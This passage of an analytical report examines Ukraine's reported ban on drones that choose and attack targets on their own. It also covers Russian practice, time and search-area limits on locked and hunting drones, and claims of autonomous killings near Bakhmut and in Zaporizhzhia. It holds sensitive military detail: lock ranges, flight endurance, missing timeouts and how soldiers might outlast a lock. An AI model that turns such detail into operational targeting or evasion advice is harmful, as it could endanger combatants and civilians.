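Investigators with a working module could test it on a workbench by playing it recorded video of a petrol station, a military truck and an ambulance and noting which objects it selects as targets. They could then play video of empty fields to see how long it keeps searching and what command it sends to the controls when it stops. None of the published accounts mentions such a test. It would show how that module behaves with the settings it had when it came down, but another crew may have set up the same type of drone differently.

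## What the two governments permit

A crew's settings depend partly on what its government allows. Ukraine reportedly forbids its drones to choose and attack targets without human approval, but outsiders know the ban only from descriptions of it. Russia's drones are better evidence of what it permits than anything its officials have said.

### A ban without a public text

Most accounts of the ban go back to a press event that the Ukrainian embassy in London held in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist there about a 2024 test of drones that picked their own targets. He said the technology was never widely used because the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which relays the magazine's report, adds that according to people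 at the event, a human has to take part in identifying and confirming the target, though AI can do much of the work before that.

Other reports word the ban differently. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) describes a ban on fully autonomous lethal action, with human verification before any strike. Tom's Hardware mentions only the targeting of humans, which might let software choose an empty truck as a target. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua also limits the ban to enemy personnel, but describes it as covering any use of AI in the final stage. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, describes a ban on any use of AI in the final stage, whatever the target. Read literally, this would outlaw target lock, which the ministry openly promotes,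 so his wording is probably imprecise. These reports seem to share one origin, so the number of reports that support a version doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

Neither Glavcom nor SOFX names an order, gives a date or mentions exceptions. SOFX reports that the ministry did not comment on the legal status of fully autonomous weapons. The ban could be a formal order, a classified instruction or a policy that officials repeat to manufacturers.

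*The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet of guidelines from the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, is the best clue to the ban's formal status. Two academics wrote it with two officers from the legal department of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, and defence ministry lawyers advised them. It cites a 2017 ministry order on humanitarian law and a 2024 doctrine on unmanned systems, but no ban on autonomous attack, and it says the armed forces lack "clear regulations" on using such systems. The Ukrainian edition dates from December 2025, and one of the four who wrote it heads the legal department, so he would surely have known of a published ban. The ban was therefore secret or informal, or the ministry issued it after that edition. A later date is hard to reconcile with Kokhanovskyy's account, since he blames the ban for two years without wider use.

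The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says publicly that a human operator makes the final decision on both the selection of a target and the attack. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's Defense AI Center A1, has denied that Ukraine is developing fully autonomous weapons and stressed that people still make the last decision, Euromaidan Press reports. These statements are evidence of policy, but they are not orders that bind soldiers.

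### What counts as approval

The ban seems to require that a human approve the target, but not that the human can still stop the attack. The ministry insists on a human decision, but on the same page it describes drones that lock onto a target and carry on after jamming has cut the link, so it evidently accepts approval given before the link fails.

It is harder to say whether approving an area counts as approving a target. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search ten kilometres of road and hit any military truck. The officer has chosen the place and the kind of vehicle, but the software chooses the truck. The ministry's wording suggests that this isn't enough, because it reserves target selection for the operator. Kokhanovskyy's drones also searched a designated area, and he says the ban still stopped wider use. The Geneva Call definition of an autonomous system fits this reading too.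 It covers drones that choose targets "within predefined mission parameters", so a drone can still count as autonomous when a person has set those parameters.

The Azov officer who described the Hornet's "hunting mode" treated an attack without an operator as an option. He presented having an operator make the decision as his own unit's policy, which is odd because the ministry requires it of everyone.

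Major Danylo Polozhukho of the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, part of the 3rd Army Corps, had no part in the 2024 test and was firmer. According to Glavcom, he told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control and does not use drones that select and strike targets by themselves. He attributed this to Ukraine's respect for humanitarian law and its caution about civilian casualties. He doesn't mention a ban either in the words Glavcom quotes. Each officer speaks only for his own unit, so both accounts can be true, but if they are, officers in the same army have quite different understandings of what they are allowed to do.

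The table applies the ban, as people at the event described it, to three kinds of attack. The last column is inference.

| Attack | What the human approves | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot locks onto a truck and then loses the link | That truck, seconds before impact | Allowed, since the ministry promotes it |
| A crew stores pictures of one car, and the drone looks for it | That car, before launch | Probably allowed, if approval before launch counts |
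| An officer assigns a road and a type of vehicle, and the software picks one | The place and the type | Probably forbidden, though the Azov officer describes it as an option |

The second case shows that the age of the approval matters. When a pilot locks on at 500 metres, the approval is a few seconds old at impact. During its test, the D4 strike drone flew off course in the rain for about 20 minutes before it found the right car. In that time a soldier could have parked the car and a civilian could have driven it away. None of the descriptions of the ban mentions an expiry time for approvals.

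### What the military lawyers recommend

The Geneva Call guidelines are much stricter than the ban appears to be. They call for human control over the moment of attack as well as the choice of target. They advise crews not to use autonomous drones in densely populated areas unless imperative military necessity requires it. Elsewhere, they recommend the drones only where the crew knows how many civilians are present, can watch the area continuously and can intervene. They also recommend that each system go through technical certification, a legal review and a check that it can neutralise itself if something goes wrong before it is used in combat.

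They also advise that an autonomous drone should automatically switch to a safe mode when it loses communication, for example by returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. The Ukrainian edition uses a verb closer to "must" and allows only those three responses. A Hornet that kept hunting trucks after losing its link would break this recommendation.

An FPV drone with a target lock probably falls outside the same clause. The guidelines define an autonomous system as one that can detect, identify, select and attack targets on its own, and here the pilot selects the target. But the general checklist for all drones causes a similar problem. It requires the crew to activate emergency termination modes before launch, identify the target again in real time during the mission and cancel the attack if any doubt arises. A termination mode that destroys the drone whenever the link fails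 would make terminal guidance useless against jamming, but if the drone flies on without a link, the crew can't cancel the attack.

The guidelines leave this conflict unresolved. They are not binding, and their Ukrainian title calls them methodological recommendations. The checklist forbids launch until the crew has confirmed every point, but it also lets a superior commander authorise the launch without that confirmation. A crew that ignores the advice may still break the humanitarian law it is based on, and the guidelines state that autonomy doesn't remove anyone's legal responsibility.

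Their advice on records would help more with enforcement. They recommend that crews log each mission and document why they chose the target. For a locked attack, a recording of the pilot confirming the lock would be good evidence that a human had approved the attack. Mako warns that drones that work without a link may leave no operator log or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

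### Purchases, points and plans

The ministry wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front. The ban allows this because the software may only keep a drone on a target that its pilot has chosen. But some of the same components can also find targets, and the government is helping companies build them. Its Avengers Labs platform gives Ukrainian firms 5 million labelled battlefield frames for training, according to the ministry. The targets in these frames include infantry as well as tanks and artillery. UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data* reported that the cabinet has also let companies train drone software on such data, which Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko said would speed up autonomous systems.

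Soldiers have a more immediate incentive. Ukraine rewards units with E-points for destroying Russian equipment or killing Russian personnel, which they can spend on the government's Brave1 marketplace. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that units earn an additional point, worth roughly 10,000 hryvnias of equipment, for each confirmed target destroyed by a drone with the guidance system. A Vyriy-10 with the TFL-1 module costs 18,500 hryvnias, so the bonus pays for more than half the drone.

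If guidance adds about 10 percent to a drone's price, as the makers claim, it costs around 1,700 hryvnias per drone, and one bonus point covers that for about six drones. A unit that destroys a target with every sixth drone would therefore recover the cost of the modules even if they never improved its hit rate. Since only confirmed strikes count, crews also have a reason to keep a second drone watching. As the article describes it, though, the bonus doesn't depend on whether the pilot or the software picked the target.

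Senior officials want to go further than target lock. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the next step was cheap drones that "search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. He expects Russia to counter Ukraine's medium-range strikes eventually and wants something new ready by then. His own ministry reportedly bans the kind of autonomous attack he described. He may have assumed that an operator would still approve each target, but he didn't mention one.

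Others have spoken more carefully. In April, officials led by Kyrylo Budanov, who ran Ukraine's military intelligence for most of the war, announced plans for autonomous combat systems that identify targets and manoeuvre independently. This report's only source for the plan is an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Ukraine Plans AI-Driven Autonomous Combat Systems for Battlefield Use* (2026). The plan could fit within the ban, because identifying a target isn't the same as deciding to attack it. Tsvok told AP the same month that the future belongs to autonomous systems and that AI can automate parts of the sequence from finding a target to striking it. He thought front lines secured by closely linked smart weapons could be three to five years away.

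### Talks on relaxing the ban

Government officials are reportedly discussing looser rules with defence companies. Two outlets relayed this from New Scientist but attribute it to different people. Glavcom names Kokhanovskyy, who has an obvious interest in looser rules. He told New Scientist that he would "love to operate without that restriction", and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a human only at the last step, according to an earlier article in Small Wars Journal. Tom's Hardware cites other officials at the event, which would make the report more credible.

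Neither report describes what the government might change. The government could allow software to choose vehicles but not people, or to choose any target in an area without civilians. If the ban already covers only attacks on people, as two of the reports suggest, allowing software to choose vehicles might not require a change.

Relaxing the ban might also help Ukraine less than the companies hope. Anthony King of the University of Exeter told New Scientist that, ethics aside, human control is still more effective at this stage of the war. That fits reports from Ukrainian battlefield tests, in which pilots spotted targets that the software missed. His argument is weaker where jamming or distance prevents a pilot from seeing the target.

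On 23 September 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the UN General Assembly there was a real chance that AI, and not only people, would start making battlefield decisions as early as 2027. "We need peace before we reach this point," he said, according to Glavcom. He also called for slower development of weapons designed to harm people. A year earlier, he had predicted that drones could soon attack pre-designated targets without human involvement, according to *Zelenskyy Warns World* (Khomenko, 2025).

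Ukrainian investigators say that the software on the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July chose its exact target, so Zelenskyy presumably meant that such decisions would become common. In the passages Glavcom quotes, he did not say whether Ukraine would keep its ban if Russia went ahead without one.

### Russia's position and practice

This report has only a secondhand account of Russia's diplomatic position. Mako writes that Russia, like the United States and China, tends to resist new binding rules on autonomous weapons because it wants to keep its flexibility and military edge. He notes that Ukraine has supported UN resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. The UN talks have produced no binding rules, so neither position currently limits what drone crews may do.

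Russian statements about particular drones reveal little about policy. An anonymous industry source told TASS that an operator marks the Boomerang's target, but this describes how the product works. The defence ministry's announcement of a Geran Seeker strike concerned a single attack. Neither statement shows whether a Russian crew needs approval before letting software choose a target. Russia could well have an internal rule, as Ukraine apparently does.

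The Molniyas examined in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna and the later V2Us had no modem, so nobody could have approved a target after launch. If Russia requires human approval at all, it must accept approval given before launch. For the Molniya, that approval seems to have covered a petrol station, while the software picked the tanks. A Russian commander could argue that a human had chosen the target, and this would be hard to disprove under a rule as loosely worded as the public versions of Ukraine's.

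All the evidence for this practice comes from Ukrainian officials and from drones that Ukraine holds. In iDNES.cz's *Příští rok již možná povede válku AI*, Beskrestnov predicts that Russia will soon put similar technology into the Shahed. If it does, Ukrainian companies will have a stronger case for relaxing the ban. Mako predicts similar pressure wherever one side proves that such weapons work, even on governments that would rather keep a human in charge.

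## Limits of area and time

A person's approval of a target applies to one place at one moment, but the drone arrives later. Until the radio link fails, the crew can react to any changes. After that, the risk depends on how long the drone keeps flying and how much ground it can still reach.

### From target lock to impact

The time between target lock and impact is the distance to the target divided by the drone's speed. Suppose an FPV drone flies at 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour, and a person walks at 1.5 metres a second. The last column of the table gives the area of the circle around a stationary target from which someone could walk to it before the drone arrives.

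| Distance at lock | Time to impact | Distance a person walks | Ground within walking reach of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 20 s | 30 m | 0.3 hectares |
| 500 m | 25 s | 37.5 m | 0.4 hectares |
| 1,000 m | 50 s | 75 m | 1.8 hectares |
| 2,000 m | 100 s | 150 m | 7.1 hectares |

The area that must be empty of people grows with the square of the distance, so a lock from four times as far away requires 16 times as much empty ground. A pilot who locks onto a truck at 500 metres and sees nobody within 40 metres of it can be fairly sure that nobody on foot will reach it before impact. At 2,000 metres, he would need to know that an area the size of ten football pitches was empty, not counting the reach of the explosion.

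The pilot probably can't see much detail at long range. With a camera that spreads a 90-degree view across 1,280 pixels, a standing adult is about two pixels tall at 500 metres and about half a pixel at 2,000. A narrower lens makes people bigger but shows less of the ground around the target. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, quoted praise for software that spots a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. This helps him find trucks, but it also lets him approve an attack on something he can barely make out.

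Vehicles change the scene faster than pedestrians do. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 350 metres in 25 seconds and 1.4 kilometres in 100. In the longer interval, an ambulance could reach a targeted truck, the truck could pull up beside a bus, or its crew could climb out with their hands up. Tracking software that only follows the truck would not react to any of this.

If the target drives away, the attack also takes longer. A drone flying at 20 metres a second gains 10 metres a second on a truck driving away at 10 metres a second. If the drone locks on from 2,000 metres, it takes 200 seconds to reach the truck, which by then has travelled two kilometres and may be in a village that wasn't in the picture when the pilot confirmed the target. A locked attack has no search area, so the target's movement determines where it ends.

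These figures are upper limits on how long a drone flies beyond recall, at least for a stationary target, because the link may survive for part of the approach. If the only jammer is portable and reaches 300 metres, the pilot can still abort until the last 15 seconds, even after a lock at 2,000 metres. A large jammer could cut the link straight after the lock. Many drones also fly faster than 20 metres a second. The Kolibri would have to if its makers are right that it can hit targets moving at 80 kilometres an hour, or about 22 metres a second.

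Lock range is mainly a physical limit, set by how much detail the camera captures, though NORDA Dynamics extended it fivefold with successive versions of its software. Makers advertise a long lock range, and official tests encourage it. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's defence ministry describes a trial in which seven companies' drones had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. A minimum distance makes sense because the drone has to lock on before it reaches the jammer, but it also sets a minimum time between the pilot's decision and the impact.

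### Is there a timeout?

A timeout would directly limit how long a drone can hold a lock, and it needs little more than a clock in the drone's program. For instance, if a module dropped any lock after 30 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres a second could reach a stationary target only if it locked on from within 600 metres.

No maker or investigator appears to have published a timeout for a lock or a search. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies rarely publish the manuals of weapons in current use. They also have a good reason to keep a timeout secret, since soldiers who knew it could hide until it expired.

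The closest thing on record to a time limit is a self-destruct mode reported on the Hornet. Shumlianskyi (2026), drawing on Russian examinations of wreckage and on open sources, writes in *American Hornet* that the mode is programmable and varies with the drone's configuration. He gives no duration and doesn't name the trigger, which could be a clock, a low battery, a lost link or a crash that failed to set off the warhead. If the mode is meant to keep the electronics out of Russian hands, a Hornet might hunt for as long as its battery allows and destroy itself only at the end. Russian examiners have collected many Hornet remains, so the mode either doesn't always work or isn't always on.

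When time runs out, the drone can return home only if it has enough battery for the trip and a way to navigate. If it destroys itself over a road, it sets off a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms, and if it lands, it leaves a live warhead for whoever finds it. Origin Robotics says its Blaze interceptor destroys itself when it loses its connection, so an automatic response of this kind is feasible. But a strike drone built to fly on through jamming would need a delay before it destroyed itself, and nobody has published the length of such a delay.

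### Battery life and other ways an attack ends

Without a documented timeout, the battery is the only certain limit on time, and for the Hornet it is a loose one. Shumlianskyi gives a cruising speed of 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and a Russian estimate of 130 to 145 kilometres for its range. These figures imply 65 to 87 minutes in the air, less than the two hours reported elsewhere. If the road it patrols is 80 kilometres from the launch site, it has about 25 to 40 minutes left to search. In half an hour at 100 kilometres an hour, it could fly along a ten-kilometre section of road five times.

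The Hornet's final dive takes only seconds from its lock range, which Shumlianskyi puts at an average of 300 to 500 metres. If the software picks the target without an operator, the drone therefore spends nearly all its time beyond human control searching. A timeout on the search could cut that time from half an hour to five minutes, while a timeout on the lock would do very little.

Quadcopters run out of power sooner. Technicians told The New York Times that many AI-enhanced weapons have a short battery life and brief flight times. They considered this a weakness, but it also limits how long a drone can remain dangerous in the air after it picks the wrong target or loses its way.

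An attack can also end because the guidance fails, and then nobody decides where the drone comes down. Shumlianskyi mentions reports of Hornets that missed because the automatic dive didn't allow for small obstacles or the drone couldn't turn tightly enough.

*Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes a Ukrainian swarm system whose bombers keep attacking until they recognise that the target is destroyed. If they fail to recognise this, they could presumably go on until the bombs or the battery ran out. A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers that can carry up to 25 small bombs each, and the system's developers have tested groups of up to 25 drones. The software times each bomber's actions based on the bomber's distance to the target, remaining battery power and ammunition. The system still relies on a working link, because the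 operator orders the strikes using video marked by the reconnaissance drone and can abort the mission.

### How crews set a search area

Search areas apply to drones that look for targets themselves. Public descriptions are usually clear about who sets the area but vague about what would stop the drone from leaving it.

| Drone | Search area | What keeps the drone inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Azov's Hornets in "hunting mode" | A section of road, or a whole road | An order to the crew; a boundary in the program is unconfirmed |
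| The three-drone swarm | A target zone set by the operator | Probably the program, plus the abort command while the link works |
| Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia | A petrol station or its surroundings | The programmed destination; no known boundary |
| V2U, by Beskrestnov's account | A direction from the launch site | The battery |

Azov's sections of road are the best-described example of a limit set by orders. Azov uses them to direct crews where to hunt, which probably helps the crews avoid chasing the same trucks. But the officer who described the sections to The War Zone didn't say that a Hornet searching for targets by itself would ignore a truck 500 metres past the end of its crew's section.

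The size of the search area in the Zaporizhzhia petrol station case depends on which report is right. The Insider writes that the operators sent the drone towards a specific station, which could mean an area a few dozen metres across. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says they sent it to the general vicinity, which could mean several streets. The drone crashed before it got there and killed three people, so the size of the area made no difference to them. Even a tight search area restricts only what the drone may choose to attack, and people anywhere along its route are exposed if it crashes.

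A software boundary is fairly easy to program. ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot whose planning software Janes identified in the Spiderweb footage, has a geofence function that can turn an aircraft back at a stored boundary. But the program compares that boundary with the drone's estimated position, which becomes less accurate when satellite navigation is jammed. A two-kilometre error in the estimate shifts the effective boundary by the same distance.

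An expert told UNN in September 2026 that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres on its own, an error along the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to guide the drone to the area first and let it search only from there. This keeps the person responsible for the boundary during the long part of the flight, but only if the link lasts that long. The D4 that lost its way in light rain shows how far an error can carry a drone. Even at 60 kilometres an hour, a drone flies 20 kilometres in 20 minutes off course.

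Another option is to arm the warhead only at the destination, so a drone that comes down early doesn't explode. The SBU's account of Operation Spiderweb could describe this, but it fits an ordinary contact fuze just as well.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who described Ukraine's ban on full autonomy, makes the boldest claim about a search area. Smith describes him in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up.

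By his account, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters with onboard AI to search a set section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in the Donetsk region. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, attacking whatever their software recognised. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

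If this happened as he described, only the limits of the search area protected anyone. The drones would have attacked every person they recognised, including Ukrainian soldiers, medics and villagers, so the crew had to be sure that none were inside the area and that the drones would stay there. Kokhanovskyy, as reported, doesn't explain how the drones detected the edge of the area. Battery life alone would not have reliably kept them inside it. Three to five kilometres in ten minutes is only 18 to 30 kilometres an hour, and if they had enough power for another ten minutes at that speed, they could have flown back to the Ukrainian positions.

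The evidence for the deaths is thin. Glavcom reports that there is no video of the attack and that the conclusion rests on the later flight. Soldiers and trucks near Bakhmut were also exposed to artillery, mines and ordinary drones. A body seen afterwards could have been there before the test, and nobody has mentioned earlier pictures that would rule this out. If "a couple" means two, three victims or targets are reported for the ten drones, and there is no account of what the other seven or so did. They may have missed, hit the same truck, found nothing or attacked something not seen on the later flight.

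Kokhanovskyy's part in the test is unclear. Tom's Hardware calls him a drone maker and technology supplier. He says "we" when he talks about launching the drones, but none of the reports puts him in command or at the launch site. He also has a commercial reason to present the technology as proven, since he makes drones and wants looser rules. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test and probably won't.

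The date is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy spoke in June 2026, and Glavcom places the test "two years ago", during the Ukrainian counteroffensive. But Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking at Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal and Tom's Hardware both give 2024, but they may have just subtracted two years. A 2023 test would be harder to believe on technical grounds, because the first report of a Ukrainian FPV drone with target lock came in March 2024.

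A test in 2024 is still plausible. A drone that flies at anything its software labels as a person or a vehicle needs less reliable recognition than one that must tell a soldier from a civilian, and a team that expects to lose all ten drones can tolerate many failures. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told The Kyiv Independent in 2025 that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations but that mass deployment was still far off. Kokhanovskyy's account of a one-off test should count as a credible but unconfirmed claim that a test took place, and a weaker claim that it killed anyone.

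Similar claims had been made before. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish quadcopter, the Kargu-2, might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but Glavcom notes that nobody confirmed any deaths. In October 2023 *New Scientist*, which later published Kokhanovskyy's account, reported a claim by the Ukrainian company Saker that its Scout drones had attacked without human oversight. Like Kokhanovskyy's, that claim came from a maker. Kokhanovskyy goes further than either earlier claim because he describes the victims of a particular operation. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* stated in August 2026 that his account was still the only evidence that such a system had killed soldiers.

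Investigators of the strike in Zaporizhzhia a month after he spoke have the names of the dead, wreckage from the same type of drone and code that Ukrainian officials say they have read, but nobody from the side that launched it has described its orders. The case near Bakhmut has such a description, but no names, wreckage or code.

### Why people still choose the targets of deep strikes

The Kyiv Independent wrote in 2025 that there was "no chance" Ukraine would let its deep-strike drones select their own targets any time soon, because they spend too much time over Russian cities and civilians. Autonomous target selection seems an obvious fit for long-range attacks, since most of the flight is beyond the reach of an ordinary radio link, but a drone that cruises at 180 kilometres an hour takes more than five and a half hours to fly 1,000 kilometres. If its software were allowed to attack throughout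 the flight, every town on the route would be part of its search area.

The newspaper presents this as its own assessment and doesn't cite an order. It fits the ministry's general rule that a person must approve the target, and it also makes practical sense because refineries, depots and factories don't move. Planners can choose one from satellite pictures days in advance, so letting the software choose would add risk with very little benefit.

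The software mostly helps the drone find the target that planners chose. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company compares the camera's view with a map for the final correction, and that she still believes a human should make the final decision. She also said that after a long loss of communication the system can recognise the target and make the final approach. In that case, a human made the decision before launch, perhaps hours earlier. The delay is less worrying for an oil refinery than for a truck, but the refinery's workers can change shifts in the meantime.

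Even when the target is fixed, the software may have some choice in what the drone hits. The founder of the Ukrainian company X-Drone told The New York Times that the company had trained software to hunt for and identify a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. A large depot has dozens of tanks, so planners might pick the depot and leave the software to pick the tank. That would be much the same division of labour as Ukrainian investigators describe for the Molniya and the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, but the surroundings are different. An error of 200 metres inside a large depot may still leave the drone among tanks, while in a city it could send the drone into a block of flats.

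### Are search areas getting wider?

Ukraine's drones can fly further than they used to, but a longer range does not necessarily mean a larger search area. A drone can fly 150 kilometres to one chosen building and have no search area.

The Azov officer, who gives the clearest account of how the drones' range has grown, says the basic Hornet is a tactical drone with a maximum range of 50 kilometres. Azov began testing versions with new engines and communications in early winter and using them in combat in January or February 2026. The units make these changes themselves, and by changing the engine they exceeded a physical limit that the manufacturer had built in. They might also alter a software limit if they had access to the program.

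His reasons for striking deeper suggest that the search areas will keep growing. Close to the front, he says, a man with a backpack carries the supplies. Further back they move by car, then by truck, then by long-haul trailer, so each hit destroys more cargo, and Russia has a much bigger area to defend. The choice of search area also matters more at that depth. Hardly anyone except soldiers uses a track just behind the front line, but a truck on the road from Rostov to Mariupol could be carrying groceries.

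Drones like the D4, which looks for one photographed car, would let people choose a more distant target without creating a wide search area. The Kyiv Independent estimated that this could extend last-mile targeting to 100 kilometres or more. The software would have to reject many more cars on the way, but people would still have chosen the target.

The strongest sign of wider search areas comes from Crimea. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine was testing AI systems there that select targets independently. Meduza adds that there were no reports of deaths from those attacks as of late August 2026. Ukraine says Russia had been testing its own autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Both places have many civilians, and Ukraine regards those in Crimea as its own citizens.

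Tests don't show what ordinary units do. According to UNIAN, Dmytro Zhluktenko, the analyst from the 413th regiment, said in August that every system then deployed on the battlefield still had a human in the loop "to a significant extent". That wording allows for exceptions, and he spoke only of Ukrainian systems. Fedorov's remark, as Meduza reports it, doesn't specify how much ground each drone in Crimea may search or for how long.

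## Limits on the kind of target

A drone that picks its own targets needs a limit on target class as well as on search area, because even a small area can hold both an army truck and a bread van. Makers and units describe several limits on class, but most concern what the software can recognise or what the pilot happens to choose.

### What a drone recognises and what it may attack

CSIS divides target recognition into three steps. The software scans the picture for anything of interest, estimates what each object most likely is and then follows it. Whether the drone may attack depends on a separate rule, which could be a second list in the program or an order to the crew.

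The types of object a drone's software can identify can differ a lot from the types it is allowed to attack. Software from the Ukrainian firm ZIR System can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air-defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. The program could use the civilian car label either to attack those cars or to avoid them, and CSIS doesn't report which labels, if any, it rules out as targets. CSIS found in March 2025 that people still decided on each attack, so the difference mattered less then. But ZIR System is working towards drones that find and attack targets by themselves within a set zone.

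Recognising more types of object can make a drone safer. A network that hasn't been trained on ambulances will probably either fail to detect one or label it as the most similar type it was trained on, such as "van" or "truck". To spare ambulances, engineers have to train the network to recognise them and then keep them off the list of permitted targets.

Reports often merge the list of targets a drone can recognise with the list of those it will attack. Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that neural networks detect enemy equipment and personnel, and that a human still makes the final choice of target, according to Glavcom. Without its second half, this statement sounds like a description of drones that hunt people. An expert in UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* said that a drone can carry a database of images of tanks, armoured vehicles and specialised transport and carry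 out its task alone. He didn't explain whether it would attack everything in the database. LB.ua likewise writes that AI helps the Bumblebee pick out a particular target from a database of targets, with or without a pilot. Even the officials who read the code of the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia spoke of types that the drones had learned to recognise and attack, as if these were always the same.

### Locks that accept anything

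An ordinary target lock is not restricted to particular kinds of target. When NORDA's test pilot turned his drone towards the van he was sitting in, Underdog briefly offered him a lock on the van. According to The Kyiv Independent, a pilot can send such a drone towards whatever he selects on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher. CSIS reports that with VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems, the pilot confirms the target by eye and the software locks onto the point he selects.

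The makers do use software to limit who can use the weapons, but these limits don't restrict the choice of target. VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting. Velhan reports that TFL-1 works only on Ukrainian systems and that Russian forces couldn't put a captured module on their own drones.

The only limits on the kinds of target these drones can attack are the pilot's eyesight, judgement and orders. This makes sense because a pilot may need to hit a doorway, a patch of trench or a heap of branches with a gun under it, and no list of target classes would cover them all. Software that only matches a patch of the picture also couldn't enforce such a list, because it can't identify what it is following.

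### Restrictions on record

TFL-1's blue mode for armoured targets is better understood as an aid to hitting them than as a restriction, because the pilot can switch to the red mode to attack something else. Velhan reports that units use the module against people as well as equipment.

The minimum target size for the Kolibri version of TFL-1 doesn't limit the class of target either. 24 Канал reports that the module recognises objects of at least one square metre. An adult 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide would fill a rectangle of about 0.9 square metres, so a person standing alone is just below the advertised minimum, while any family car is well above it. The figure describes what the camera and software can follow, and the makers don't present it as a safeguard.

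X-Drone's software comes closer to a real limit on the class of target. A network trained only on fixed objects such as oil-storage tanks has no label for a truck, so it can't search for one. It might still mistake a water tank or a grain silo for its target, though planners can reduce that risk by sending the drone to a known depot. The limit lasts only until someone retrains the network. The New York Times points out that developers could train attack software to hunt almost anything, including a bus or a lectern where someone is speaking.

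Strike videos from the Azov corps show the software recognising targets and the operator approving the attack as separate steps. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* summarises the German newspaper Bild's analysis of the videos. In the footage, filmed near Dobropillia in the Donetsk region, green boxes mark possible targets and purple boxes mark objects the software has recognised. A box turns red only when the operator approves the attack with the cursor. The software can follow several objects at once, and the operator can prioritise them.

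A Ukrainian source involved in using the drones told Bild that the videos are genuine, but said specialists prefer the term "advanced computer vision" to AI. Sergey Sumlenny, who heads the European Resilience Initiative Center in Berlin, said Ukraine wasn't using fully automatic strikes because the front was too chaotic and drones might hit friendly equipment. The videos support his account, but they can't show what a drone would do about an object in a purple box if the link failed before anyone approved the attack. In the "hunting mode" that the Azov officer described, a Hornet could attack it without approval.

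The government accelerator Brave1 made a broader promise in June 2026, when its spokesman told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human". That could mean approving a strike on a particular truck or on any truck on a certain road.

### Why interceptors are an easier case

Interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, rely much less on a class limit. On the LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, the software highlights an aircraft at up to two kilometres, depending on the weather. The operator checks the aircraft by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the drone flies to the target by itself. The pilot can still control the thrust and set off the 500-gram warhead. F-Drones has fitted the system to every LITAVR built since March 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR*.

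Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so there are few civilian aircraft for the software to confuse with a Shahed. Kate Bondar of CSIS also sees a stronger practical case for AI in interceptors than in attacks on ground targets. She told The Kyiv Independent that Russian drones have begun to dodge interceptors, and that software can react faster than a pilot who sees a delayed picture and can't feel gusts of wind.

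Using terminal guidance against targets in the air isn't completely safe. Ukraine's own aircraft and long-range drones fly there too, and an interceptor that misses falls to the ground. The safety it does have comes mostly from the surroundings rather than the guidance. According to the Ukrainian outlet Defender Media, the LITAVR's guidance works essentially like an ordinary FPV drone's. Good results against Shaheds would therefore be poor evidence that similar software could safely choose among vehicles on a road.

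### Who is a soldier, and whose

Bondar told The Kyiv Independent in 2025 that recognition software can tell a tank from a person, but that distinguishing between a Russian soldier and a Ukrainian one, "or even a soldier and a civilian, has not been solved". She partly blames training material from cheap analogue cameras. Cameras have improved in the year or so since, but no maker appears to have published a test showing that the software can now make these distinctions.

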